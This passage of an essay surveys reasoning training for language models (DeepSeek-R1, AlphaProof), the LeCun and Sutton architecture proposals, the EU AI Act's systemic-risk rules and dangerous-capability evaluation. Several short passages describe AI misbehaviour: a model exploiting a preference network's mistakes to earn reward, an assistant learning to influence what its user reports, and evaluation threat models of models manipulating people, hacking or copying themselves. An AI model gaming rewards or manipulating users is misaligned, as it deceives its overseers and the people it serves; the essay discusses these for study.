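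| Answer | Remainder given | Reward for accuracy | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | +1.73 |
| B | 2 | 0 | −0.58 |
| C | 4 | 0 | −0.58 |
| D | 2 | 0 | −0.58 |

The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The format reward is the same for all four answers, so it cancels out. Training then adjusts the weights to make the tokens in answer A more likely and those in the other answers less likely. If three answers had been right, each right answer would have had an advantage of only 0.58, and the wrong one −1.73. A rare success therefore has a larger effect than a common one. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, their rewards don't differ, so the model learns nothing from comparing them.

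Two restrictions keep the model from changing too abruptly. The first compares an answer's probability under the new weights with its probability under the old ones, and stops rewarding further change once the ratio passes a limit. With a limit of 1.2, for example, making answer A more than 20% likelier than before brings no further benefit in that update. The second is a penalty for moving too far from an earlier copy of the model.

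An older method, proximal policy optimization, uses a second network to estimate the expected reward, much as MuZero predicts a value. The group average makes that network unnecessary, which saves computation. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* quotes a researcher who called DeepSeek-R1 "quite influential".

DeepSeek sampled 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every training step, or about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%, far above the average human contestant's score.

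R1-Zero's answers also grew longer during training. It increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, and at one point it suddenly began using the word "wait" more often. DeepSeek had not given it examples of this behaviour while training it by reward, though the pretraining text presumably included many examples of people correcting themselves.

R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same solution, and it was weaker at tasks such as writing. To build R1, a more useful model, DeepSeek added thousands of conversational examples and further rounds of training. It also rewarded R1 for keeping to one language, which made its reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered its performance.

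Helpfulness was harder to reward because no program can mark it right or wrong. DeepSeek trained another network to predict which answers people would prefer, but used its scores in only the last 400 of the final 1,700 training steps. With more training on those scores, R1 could learn to exploit the network's mistakes and earn high scores without being more helpful.

### Why tree search was harder in ordinary language

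DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search and reported that it did not work well. A chess player usually has a few dozen legal moves, while a language model has many thousands of possible next tokens and may need thousands of tokens to solve a problem. DeepSeek limited how far the search could branch at each point, but the search could then get stuck on poor solutions. The search also needed a network to judge unfinished solutions, and that network was difficult to train.

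AlphaProof avoided much of this difficulty because a tactic is a complete logical step. Lean rejects invalid tactics immediately and lists what remains to be proved. A half-written solution in English may contain a mistake that nobody notices until the end.

DeepSeek's result does not rule out tree search for language models. *DeepSearch* (2025) uses it during reasoning training, treating each 256-token piece of a solution as one move and allowing up to 64 moves per solution. Longer pieces reduced the number of branches and made the search less likely to find a correct solution.

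### What the new systems kept from MuZero

| Part of MuZero | Gato | AlphaProof | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training by reward | No | Yes, from Lean | Yes, mainly for correct final answers |
| Tree search | No | Yes | No, though it can reconsider in writing |
| Learned dynamics | No | No, Lean calculates what follows | No separate model |
| Self-generated experience | No | Yes | Yes |

None of the three kept MuZero's main innovation, the learned dynamics function. AlphaProof does not need one because Lean calculates the next position exactly. R1-Zero does not need one to predict its next text, which is the current text plus the added token. A doctor choosing a treatment cannot be certain what will follow. A language model can write a prediction of what a drug will do, but the prediction's accuracy is limited by what the model has learned about medicine.

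AlphaProof and R1-Zero both learn from their own attempts and depend on an automatic check of the results. This training favours abilities that a program can mark, such as mathematics and coding. Breaking into a computer system is also easy to check, because the attack either works or fails. Reasoning training could therefore improve some dangerous abilities faster than it improves judgement or tact.

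### Does reasoning training add new abilities?

R1-Zero's improvement on the AIME could mean that it learned to solve new kinds of problem, or that it became more reliable at solving problems the pretrained base model could already solve occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish between these explanations in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem.

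They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of two problems on each attempt, and after training it solves one of them 90% of the time and the other never. With one attempt per problem, its average has risen from 2% to 45%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model has a 99% chance of solving each, while the trained model still solves only one.

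Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. Trained models did better with one attempt, but base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the single-attempt score from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the score with 256 attempts.

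A model with enough attempts might guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for the hardest problems the models had solved. For 24 of 25 school-level problems, the base model had produced at least one valid line of reasoning. Guessing is also an unlikely explanation in programming, where code has to pass several tests. The result is good evidence that training mostly made these models' existing abilities more reliable and sometimes made them lose rare solutions.

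They had different results with distillation, in which a smaller model learns from solutions written by a stronger one. A model trained on R1's solutions beat its base model no matter how many attempts each was given. The smaller model had evidently gained an ability from R1, but this does not settle how R1 acquired it.

The value of a rare success depends on whether anyone can recognise it. If a base model gives 256 answers to a business question and one is excellent, someone still has to find it. In Lean, the checker identifies a correct proof automatically, so a model that succeeds only once in many attempts is useful.

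AlphaProof's results suggest the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found. Hubert and colleagues compared versions of AlphaProof from different stages of its reinforcement learning. The final version solved about 30% of past olympiad problems with only 300 simulations, and earlier versions could not reach that level even with vastly more search. Training had extended what AlphaProof could achieve within any search budget they tried. However, AlphaProof is a different kind of system and had far more training than many of the models that Yue and colleagues tested, one of which was trained for only 832 steps.

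The length of a task also matters. Suppose a proof needs 100 correct steps in a row. A base model that gets each step right 80% of the time would complete the proof about once in five billion attempts. If training raises the accuracy of each step to 99%, the model succeeds more than a third of the time. In principle the base model could already produce the proof, but it would need too many attempts to be practical, so for long tasks, making existing skills more reliable can amount to adding a new ability.

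Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to current methods and left open whether a model trained for much longer would overtake its base model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes in response that a curriculum, which controls the order or difficulty of the training problems, can take a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model. This might help because, under DeepSeek's formula, a model learns nothing from a hard problem if every sampled answer is wrong, so it may first need easier problems that it can sometimes solve.

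Jerry Tworek, who worked on reinforcement learning at OpenAI, is doubtful for another reason. According to 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), he once thought large-scale reinforcement learning was the last step needed for AGI, which in 2024 he expected the following year. He then saw test scores rise much faster than reliability in real work. Researchers build training tasks around the abilities they want and test models on similar tasks, while users bring problems nobody anticipated. Tworek has since co-founded a company to develop a different architecture, so he has a commercial interest in this conclusion. His criticism is compatible with large gains in mathematics, where training and use both involve precisely stated problems.

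### Proofs of open problems

Hubert and colleagues (2025) described research mathematics as a considerable further step because it requires developing new concepts as well as solving set problems. By late 2026, AI systems were proving major open conjectures.

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The problem, open since the late 1970s, concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In larger tables, too, they differ only in their plus and minus signs.

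That small difference makes the permanent much harder to calculate. A computer can find the determinant of a 20-by-20 table in a few thousand operations, but the permanent, written out directly, has about 2.4 billion billion terms. Shortcuts exist, but they also become impractical as the table grows. The new proofs establish that, for ordinary numbers, no method using only additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent while keeping the number of operations below a fixed power of the table's size. Both proofs have versions that Lean can check.

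A month earlier, OpenAI had released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The other half, about the masses of the theory's particles, was still open in late November. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), the outside experts who accepted the proof, wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that it did not properly credit the earlier human work it relied on.

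AI systems have also become much better at translating mathematics into Lean. In 2024 AlphaProof needed experts to translate the olympiad problems. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which people had proved in the 1990s. Dozens of AI agents wrote the computer-checked proof in 11 days under one researcher, according to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026).

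These results do not settle the dispute over reasoning training, because they do not show how often the base models would have found the same proofs.

### How the 2021 predictions turned out

Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* that AGI would look more like MuZero than GPT-3, because he thought GPT-3 did not scale. He was right that learning from reward would matter and that stronger systems could use more computation on a hard problem. If he also meant that text prediction had little more to offer, he was wrong, since larger and better pretraining kept improving models. R1-Zero also needed neither MuZero's tree search nor its learned dynamics model.

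Gwern came closer in 2020 by predicting that large pretrained models would be vital components that developers could plug into other systems. AlphaProof fits this description well, since its pretrained network proposes tactics, while a search explores sequences of them and Lean checks each step.

Paul Christiano's most accurate prediction, made in 2021, was that the powerful systems of the next decade would learn mostly by imitating human behaviour over short spans, and then from much smaller amounts of feedback on longer tasks. R1-Zero was trained in roughly this way, first to predict text one token at a time and then with rewards for complete solutions. Christiano did not predict how much those rewards would help in mathematics.

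He also expected transformative AI to come from a crowded and well-funded field. Language models attracted enormous investment, and R1's main ingredients were already familiar to researchers, which supports his account of progress. But AI has not yet changed the economy as much as the industrial revolution did, so both his prediction and Yudkowsky's suggestion that AGI might emerge from a neglected line of work remain unresolved.

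Yudkowsky did better on mathematics, and not only in the bet about gold medals. He had guessed that automated theorem proving needed something like the neural tree search behind AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, and AlphaProof used such a search. A year later, however, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores with proofs written in ordinary prose within the contest's time limit, so formal search turned out to be unnecessary at that level.

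Christiano had separately given a 4% chance that an AI system would solve an olympiad's hardest problem by 2025. AlphaProof solved problem 6 from 2024, which Hubert and colleagues call that year's hardest. But Christiano had specified that problem 3 would count instead if it was about combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. That was the case in 2024, and AlphaProof failed to solve problem 3. By his rule, its success on problem 6 did not count against his forecast, although it was the kind of achievement he had thought unlikely.

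Yudkowsky's doubt that a larger GPT would do real science is harder to judge. Developers did not simply enlarge GPT-3, so his exact claim remains untested. If he meant language models more broadly, the proof of VP ≠ VNP is strong evidence against him. But he also thought that science requires asking new questions, and people had posed the VP versus VNP question decades earlier.

Neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano predicted that a language model would learn to do much of its searching in its written reasoning. Yudkowsky had expected deliberate thought to require a change of architecture, but DeepSeek obtained a limited form of it by training an existing model differently.

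Success in mathematics has also settled less about AGI than some people expected. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague, wrote in remarks introducing the 2021 discussion that good theorem proving would be "a hair's breadth away from full AGI". AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians failed to prove for decades, yet researchers still disagree about whether AGI is close, partly because these systems have trouble learning from experience while in use. Soares may still be right about how little time remains, but theorem proving has turned out to be easier to achieve without lasting learning than he suggested.

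## AMI and OaK: two proposals for what language models lack

Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton, both Turing Award winners, think that scaling up language models will not produce general intelligence because their design lacks necessary parts. LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta until late 2025 and now chairs AMI Labs, a company in Paris. Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning and co-author of *Reward is enough*, has started Oak Lab in Toronto with his former student Khurram Javed. Both want an agent that predicts the results of its actions and plans over long periods. LeCun expects the agent to learn mostly by watching the world, and Sutton by acting in it.

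### LeCun's six modules

An adolescent can learn to drive in about 20 hours. A self-driving system may need thousands of trials of reinforcement learning just to find out that a car skids if it takes a bend too fast. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, suggests that the adolescent has the advantage of a world model. People already know how heavy objects move before they first sit behind a wheel, and they learn much of this as infants, by watching. LeCun proposed a machine with six modules that could learn in a similar way:

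- Perception estimates the current state of the world from the sensors.
- The world model fills in what the sensors miss and predicts what would follow from a sequence of actions.
- The cost module calculates a single number, the "energy", for how bad a state is for the agent.
- The actor proposes actions.
- Short-term memory keeps track of past, present and predicted states and their costs.
- The configurator adjusts the other modules for the task at hand.

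The cost module has two parts. Designers write the first, the intrinsic cost, and learning cannot change it. It might be high when a robot is near extreme heat and low when people nearby are happy. The second part, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic costs.

MuZero plans by trying different branches of a tree, but LeCun's agent would usually start with a whole sequence of actions and improve it gradually. Suppose a robot wants to slide a cup 30 centimetres and its first plan would move the cup only 20. If the cost is the square of the 10-centimetre miss, it is 100. The agent can calculate how a small change in the force would change the cost, so it increases the force slightly in the plan and repeats the calculation until no further change helps. It then carries out the first action, looks at the result and plans again.

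### Predicting representations instead of pixels

LeCun's joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, turns each image in a video into a list of numbers, called a representation, and predicts the next representation instead of the next image. The representation can leave out unpredictable details, such as the position of every blade of grass in a field, which a program that predicts video pixel by pixel has to predict.

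Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, built a particularly simple version. An encoder turns each video frame into a representation, and a predictor takes that representation and an action and calculates what the next one should be. The training loss is

loss = (predicted next representation − actual next representation)² + λ × a penalty for lack of variety

With the first part alone, an encoder could make every prediction perfect by turning every image into the same numbers, which would be useless. To prevent this, the penalty measures how far the representations are from a bell curve along 1,024 random directions. Identical representations would form a single spike and produce a large penalty. The number λ sets how much the penalty counts.

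The JEPA model learns from recordings of actions and their results, without any rewards. EfficientZero also learned to predict its next hidden state, but it learned from reward as well. The user gives the JEPA model a task by supplying a picture of the goal. The planner tries random sequences of actions, keeps those whose predicted outcomes are closest to the goal's representation, and repeats the process with similar ones until the plan stops improving.

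Maes and colleagues also tested whether the model had learned any physics. Its prediction error jumped when an object in a simulated scene suddenly moved to a random place, but rose much less when an object changed colour. LeCun says that one of the first things infants learn is that objects do not teleport. However, the scenes were simple, and the model could plan only a short way ahead.

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) built a larger version, training an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video and then a predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings. The system could pick up and place objects in two laboratories it had no data from, provided people gave it pictures of the intermediate steps. It took about 16 seconds to plan each action, compared with about four minutes for a planner that generates pixels, according to the survey *From Generation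 to Simulation* (2026). The disadvantage is that people cannot look at a representation and see what the system expects to happen.

### What LeCun's programme has measured

V-JEPA 2 failed without pictures of the intermediate steps. To move a cup, the robot's hand must first go to the cup, which can take the hand further from its final position. A planner that only tries to make the scene look more like the goal may send the hand straight to that position and leave the cup behind.

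Researchers at Meta and New York University added a second level of planning in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026). The upper level predicts in large steps and chooses an intermediate state, and the lower level works out the arm movements that lead to it. The researchers compared this with several robot models, including π0.5, which chooses movements directly from camera images and an instruction in words:

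| System | Cup in the right place | Box in the right place |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2, one level of planning | 0% | 0% |
| V-JEPA 2, two levels of planning | 70% | 60% |
| π0.5 | 68% | 36% |

With 50 trials per object, the difference between 70% and 68% is one trial. The two-level planner was clearly better with the box, and it had learned from about 1/77 as much data as π0.5. But it received pictures of the goal while π0.5 received sentences, so the comparison is rough.

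The next step, *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), included AMI researchers and gave each level its own representation, so that upper levels could leave out details that don't matter for long-range plans. They tested it on a simulated four-legged "ant" navigating a maze. The lowest level tracks the ant's legs, while the higher levels lose the leg positions but keep its place in the maze. The ant reached its goal in 18% of tests with one level, 39% with two, 73% with three and 63% with four. With three levels, its success rate was nearly twice that of a hierarchy that used the same representation at every level.

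More levels did not always help. With three levels, the system did badly at pushing a T-shaped block, probably because the recorded examples were too short to train the top level. Zhang and colleagues also used recordings of real robots, but only compared the system's plans with what the robots had done and did not run the plans on a robot.

*Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* (2026) identifies another problem: the upper level often chooses intermediate states that the lower level cannot reach. In one example, a two-level planner pulls at a drawer that a cup is blocking, while the paper's improved planner moves the cup first. After about 10,000 practice episodes, the improved planner succeeded at 50.7% of the tasks in LIBERO-Long, a set of longer simulated robot tasks.

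These are real improvements on small problems. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that AMI raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 but had about a dozen staff and no product in June. Begeek's *World models* (2026) found in September that companies in this field were still saying little about what they would sell.

### OaK: an agent that sets its own subproblems

OaK stands for "options and knowledge". An option is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop, such as "walk towards the kitchen until you are in it". The knowledge is what the agent learns about where each option leads. In the abstract of a talk, NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, Sutton lists five steps by which an agent would keep creating options for itself. For a robot learning to make tea, they might go like this:

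1. The robot constructs a feature, a signal that it calculates from its senses, such as "the kettle is heavy".
2. It sets itself the subproblem of making the kettle heavy.
3. It learns an option that solves the subproblem, which is to hold the kettle under the tap until it is heavy.
4. It learns a model of the option, which predicts that after about 40 seconds the kettle will be heavy and next to the sink.
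5. It plans with that model, treating "fill the kettle" as a single move.

Options can greatly reduce the computation that planning requires. A robot that chooses among 10 movements at each of 30 steps has 10³⁰ possible sequences. If it instead chooses among 10 options that take 10 steps each, it has only 1,000. This works only if the options are useful. In a lecture at MIT that The Tech (2026) covered, Sutton argued that the world is too complex for engineers to work out the right abstractions beforehand, so the agent has to discover them as it goes.

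Every part of an OaK agent would learn throughout its life. Each weight in its network would have its own learned step size, which controls how much a new experience changes that weight. Weights that support its knowledge of gravity could become nearly fixed, while those that support its knowledge of where the owner leaves the kettle would keep changing.

OaK is still a design. Sutton's abstract calls it a vision and refers to research on its separate parts, not to tests of a complete agent. *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* (2025) provides some evidence for one part. In its experiments, small agents learned six tasks in sequence. Agents that simply retrained their networks on each new task immediately became bad at the previous one, but an agent that planned with a single, continually updated world model did not forget. This supports Sutton's claim that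 forgetting can be overcome, but it doesn't test whether an agent can invent useful subproblems.

According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton and Javed want to build a mind with a trillion parameters that keeps learning and uses 20 watts, roughly as much power as a human brain. Sutton considers language models about a quarter of intelligence.

### The "era of experience"

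In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, one of MuZero's creators, and Sutton argue that developers have already used most of the human text that could improve a strong model, and that no such text contains discoveries people have yet to make. They expect AI systems to learn mainly from their own experience. These systems would learn over months or years rather than in short conversations, act directly through computers and instruments, and plan by predicting the effects of their actions. Their rewards would come from measured results rather than a person's opinion of what they propose to do.

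If an expert scores a health assistant's advice, for example, the assistant learns to give advice that the expert likes. If its reward instead depends on the user's sleep and resting heart rate over the following months, it could discover that some unfashionable advice works. A separate network would select which measurements to count, based on what the user wants, and change the selection when the user was dissatisfied.

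Silver and Sutton think people could use such adjustments to correct a badly chosen goal before it did serious harm, though they offer no guarantee. LeCun's intrinsic cost is fixed, so it cannot drift, but any mistake in it remains. With an adjustable goal, an agent that learns what satisfies its user may also learn to influence what the user reports.

The forecast has done well so far in mathematics, where models trained by reward have proved new theorems. Silver and Sutton also wrote that progress from human data alone was "demonstrably slowing". OpenAI's pretraining loss was almost flat at the time, but it began falling much faster in 2026. The published figures don't show how much of the newer training data was written by people, so we can't tell from them whether human text had run out.

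Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, one of several new companies that Fortune (2026) describes as pursuing continual learning. Its investors Huang and Lin write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that it aims to build a learner with no pretraining. That aim goes beyond the evidence, because the models that proved the new theorems were first trained on human text. The blog post *Experience Is More Than Reward* objects that people learn a great deal from one another through language. For example, a child can learn from a warning that a stove is hot without touching it.

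### A world model and hierarchical planning

LeCun argues that an agent needs a world model to predict the results of its actions, and that text is a poor source for learning one because it covers so little of what people learn by seeing and moving. Tech Times reports that he told an interviewer that language models "can't predict the consequences of their actions" and cannot truly reason or plan.

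This is now false as a general claim, because GPT-6 Astra built its own world models of the ARC-AGI-3 games and planned with them. LeCun could reply that these games have exact rules that a model can write as a program, and that most physical tasks do not have such rules. This narrower claim is still open. π0.5 placed the cup about as reliably as the two-level planner, so that task does not require planning with a JEPA world model, though the planner needed much less data.

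The argument for hierarchical planning is that prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible plans grows rapidly as a task gets longer. The results with the ant and the robot arm support this for agents that search through a learned model. But language models sometimes succeed at long projects, as the computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows. The argument implies that they should fail, because they produce one token at a time.

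Language already provides a hierarchy, since one line of a plan, such as "book the venue", can stand for hundreds of smaller actions. Developers can add more structure with ordinary software. In *LAGO* (2026), one agent divides a task among other agents, each with its own instructions, tools, stopping rule and check on the result. The system treats these agents as options in Sutton's sense and keeps them for reuse. Long tasks may well require hierarchical planning, but the hierarchy doesn't have to be built into the network.

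### Continual learning and long-term memory

Sutton and Javed's main argument for continual learning is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, so an agent's picture of it is always approximate and needs constant correction. A model that stops learning at release should therefore do badly in jobs where circumstances keep changing or skill takes months to develop. Long-term memory is a more modest requirement than continual learning, since an assistant could remember every customer's address without getting any better at its job.

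This prediction has held up better than the claim that language models cannot plan. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, and newer models still have trouble learning from experience while in use. The usual reply is that a system can keep its experience outside the network. *Agents in the Large* (2026) describes research on putting new knowledge either into a model's parameters or into external stores. Silver and Sutton's own definition of reinforcement learning also allows an agent to adapt through the text in its context, without changing its weights.

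A long context can replace memory only for a while. If an assistant reads and writes 50,000 words a day, a context window of a million tokens, or about 700,000 words, would be full after 14 days. From then on, the assistant would have to decide what to write down and find it again when needed. Notes work well for an address or a rule, but less well for skills that people cannot put into words, such as those a radiologist learns from looking at 10,000 scans.

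An experiment could test whether an assistant has to change its weights to learn a job. One assistant would have fixed weights and a searchable archive, and another would keep updating its weights. Both would do the same job for a year, and researchers would compare their work in the last month. Steven Byrnes argues that new ideas have to enter the weights, which implies that the assistant with the archive would do worse. If it did equally well, learning the job would not require changing the weights.

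Continual learning also matters for safety, whether or not AGI requires it, because a system whose network keeps changing after release may acquire abilities it lacked when evaluators tested it.

### Goals of its own

LeCun and Sutton both think intelligence needs a goal, because without one an agent has no basis for preferring one outcome to another. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, Sutton has argued that generative AI imitates well but cannot make real discoveries because it cannot evaluate its own output. The recent proofs refute this claim if it covers all systems built on language models. It may still be right about models that have learned purely by imitation, since the models behind those proofs also trained on problems with checkable answers.

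People chose the rewards in that training, so the goal it gave the models was not their own. LeCun's agent would not choose its goals either, since designers write its intrinsic cost. An OaK agent comes closer to setting its own goals because it invents its own subproblems, but these help it pursue a reward it did not choose.

The argument that AGI needs more independence than this is weak. An assistant that could do any job on request but did nothing between requests would satisfy most definitions based on capability. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents that pursue goals on their own for long periods give people fewer opportunities to intervene. Developers who require independent goals could therefore make a system more dangerous without making it more capable.

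### A body and household work

Some people argue that a machine cannot understand the physical world without a body to act in it. On this view, a machine might prove theorems and still be unable to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, cite this task, known as Steve Wozniak's coffee test, as a reminder that language alone is not enough for intelligence.

The prediction about housework is still consistent with this evidence. The robot arms in these experiments worked in laboratories with a few objects, and the best of them failed with the cup three times in ten. If making coffee took five steps and a robot succeeded at each step 70% of the time, it would finish only 17% of the time. But these are small research systems, and the best commercial robots may do better.

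Even if language models never do housework, that would not show that intelligence requires a body. LeCun thinks infants learn much of their physics by watching. V-JEPA 2 trained on a million hours of video and needed only 62 hours of robot recordings to control an arm, which suggests that most of the learning can happen without a body. Silver and Sutton count operating a computer or a telescope as acting in the world. Washing dishes requires a body, but Morris and colleagues treat physical skills as optional for AGI.

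### Does a hidden requirement belong in the definition?

Much of LeCun's case comes from comparing machines with children. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he argued at a conference in July 2026 that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. This is good evidence that a brain can learn a great deal from watching, but not that a machine has to learn the same way, because other methods may also work. Goldfeder and colleagues reject human intelligence as the model for AI, and they call world models "a useful mechanism", which is weaker than claiming that AGI requires them.

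They also say that a useful definition must be assessable, so they leave out subjective experience, since no test could show that a machine lacked it. The same reasoning applies to structural requirements. Suppose two assistants, one that learns by changing its network and one that learns by keeping notes, do equally well at every task for ten years and cost the same to run. Neither an employer nor someone worried about misuse would have a reason to call only the first one AGI.

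If some task requires a changing network, the assistant with notes will fail it, and a definition that includes the task will exclude that assistant without mentioning networks. LeCun's and Sutton's requirements are therefore more useful as hypotheses about how to build AGI. They can then turn out to be wrong, as the general claim that language models cannot plan did. If the requirements were part of the definition, no achievement by a language model could count against them.

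Nobody can run every test, so knowing how a system works helps to predict what it will do in situations that testers never tried. Engineers can also check directly whether a network's weights change during use, even if its behaviour gives no sign of it. These are good reasons to inspect systems as well as test them, but the findings are evidence about a system's abilities and need not be part of the definition of AGI. People who want "AGI" to name a particular kind of mind could still insist on a requirement that can't be checked through behaviour or inspection, but they would have no way of finding out whether any machine met it.

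## The EU AI Act and company safety rules: defining danger without defining AGI

Researchers have not agreed on what AGI requires, but the European Union's AI Act and the leading developers' safety policies already specify when a model needs extra safeguards. None of these rules depends on whether the model is AGI. The Act's main criteria are how broad and advanced a model is and how much computation its training took. Company policies describe particular dangerous abilities, such as hacking.

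### The EU's category of systemic risk

The Act imposes its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those "with systemic risk". According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a general-purpose model "displays significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently and can be built into many different products. GPT-3 would qualify, but a MuZero network that plays only Go would not, however much computation DeepMind used to train it. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes that precede its articles, counts models as significantly general if they have at least a billion parameters and learned from a large amount of data by self-supervision, as GPT-3 did by predicting text. In 2025 the European Commission, which enforces these rules, published guidelines with a different rough test, based on whether training took more than 10²³ operations and whether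 the model can generate language, images or video.

Springlex's *Article 51*, an unofficial copy of the law, includes the definition of systemic risk. Such a risk is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and can spread at scale. It also significantly affects the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

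High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. This definition is relative and doesn't specify any particular dangerous ability. If the best models were harmless, they would still have high-impact capabilities. A model that was among the best in 2024 may no longer meet the definition, although it can do as much damage as before.

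The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* sets out two ways a model can enter the category. Technical evaluations, including benchmarks, may show that it has high-impact capabilities, or the Commission may decide that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission can decide this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

The Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as a multiplication). GPT-3's training took about 3.1 × 10²³, so the threshold is about 32 times higher. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. If the model is still classified as a systemic risk, the developer must test it, assess and reduce the risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents.

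Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* lists criteria for the Commission's own decisions, including a model's number of parameters, the quality or size of its training data and the computation used to train it. The criteria also cover the kinds of input and output the model handles, its benchmark results, its autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the number of people and businesses that use it. The Commission can therefore consider how widely people use a model, which definitions of AGI based on capability leave out.

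Computation is easy to count, but it is only a proxy for ability, and developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount. Chinchilla outperformed a model four times its size that was trained with the same amount of computation. The count also leaves out computation used after training, though AlphaProof's score on past olympiad problems rose from 33% to 44% when DeepMind let it search for longer. LawAI uses the term "governance misspecification" for a law that targets a proxy which then becomes a worse measure of what legislators cared about. The Commission can guard against this by amending the 10²⁵ threshold and adding benchmarks, but it has to notice the problem in time.

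The Act also uses the idea of generality. Another recital, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says that thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors of generality" as well as of systemic risk. The imagined system in the first section, which could attack nearly any power grid but could not add up a bill, would fall outside the Act's systemic-risk category because it is not general-purpose, though a law based only on dangerous abilities would cover it.

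### From a path to harm to a test

Company policies start from the harm a model could do. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by Toby Shevlane and colleagues from several AI companies and research organisations, sets out much of the reasoning. It lists nine abilities to test for, including hacking, manipulating people, acquiring weapons, developing AI and spreading copies of itself. It proposes that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it pursued harmful aims of its own. It recommends separate tests for whether a model is inclined to do harm.

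The method has four steps:

1. Describe a path to harm, including who acts, what they do and what damage follows.
2. Work out which abilities each stage of the path requires.
3. Build a test for each ability.
4. Set a threshold, the result at which the developer must add safeguards or stop.

METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template that draws mainly on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, likewise has companies identify risks, analyse them and then decide whether they are acceptable.

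An abstract example shows why the third and fourth steps are difficult. Suppose a path to harm has six stages, all of which must succeed, and that success at one stage doesn't affect the chances at the next. The probability of completing the path is the product of the six separate probabilities:

| Situation | Chance at each stage | Chance of completing all six |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable system alone | 90% | 53% |
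| Unreliable system alone | 50% | 1.6% |
| Unreliable system, with a person who spots failures and allows up to three tries | 87.5% | 45% |
| System with one weak stage | 90% at five, 10% at one | 6% |
| Same system, with a person who handles the weak stage | 90% | 53% |

The same unreliable system might alarm an evaluator who saw it pass half of its tests and reassure one who saw it fail the whole path 98 times in 100. Help from a skilled person can raise the chance of completing the whole path. Someone who can only recognise a failed stage and ask for another attempt raises it from 1.6% to 45%. Someone who can carry out the one stage that the system does badly raises it from 6% to 53%. Shevlane and colleagues therefore warned that a model does not need every ability on the path, because people or other AI systems could supply the missing ones.

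The right threshold depends on how much help the evaluator assumes the system will have. If a developer accepts a 10% chance of success for the whole path, a system working alone can be allowed a success rate of up to 68% at each stage. If a helper gives the system three tries at each stage, the limit per try falls to 32% for the same overall risk.

The example also shows why policies distinguish novices from experts. Suppose a novice succeeds at each stage 20% of the time alone and 50% with a model's help. The chance of finishing rises from 0.0064% to 1.6%, about 244 times as high. An expert whose success rate at each stage rises from 85% to 90% finishes 53% of the time instead of 38%. Each novice is still much less dangerous than an expert, but there are far more novices. If 10,000 novices tried, the model would raise their expected successes from less than one to 156, while ten experts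 would go from about four to five.

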